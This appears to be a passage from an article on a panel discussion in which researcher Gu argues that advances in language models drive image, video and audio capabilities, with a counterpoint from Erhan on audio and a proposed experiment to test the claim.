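Some researchers expect progress in language models to improve the other modalities too. Gu acted on this view about four years ago, moving from robot dexterity to language models in the expectation that AI that works with symbols would advance much faster than AI that works with physical objects. On the panel, Gu traced the rise of image and video generation to the point when language models became good enough to write detailed captions for the training data.

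Gu also argued that models should reason in words, even about pictures. Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute to draw it out. A model that reasons in ordinary language can directly use what it learned from text, but it would lose that connection if it reasoned in a new code of its own. A description also helps with generation because it tends to include the causes of a scene ("a child has knocked over the glass"), and a model that has those causes is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the pixels.

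The transfer experiments fit this view. Text helped models with images far more than images helped with text, and training on written problems improved scores on visual ones. Gemini Robotics-ER also got much better at reading instruments between versions, which may fit this view too, although DeepMind doesn't say how much of the gain came from a better language model.

Some things, however, are hard to put into words. Gu gave music, tone of voice and taste as examples, and described a professional wine taster who borrowed words from dating because the vocabulary of wine had run out. If the training captions can't describe a sound, better language won't help a model produce it. Erhan was less sure that this is a real limit. The audio failures Erhan had seen looked fixable with more or better data. Users can also get around the problem by supplying a sample of the voice they want, but only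 if the model accepts sound directly.

On this view, developers should still merge modalities, because a language model needs a way to take in speech and images. But integration would follow general capability instead of producing it. A new modality would make a strong language model useful for more jobs but add little to a weak one. Researchers could test this by giving language models of different strengths the same vision and sound training. If this view is right, the stronger models should gain more on tasks that need several modalities, while text scores stay the same.
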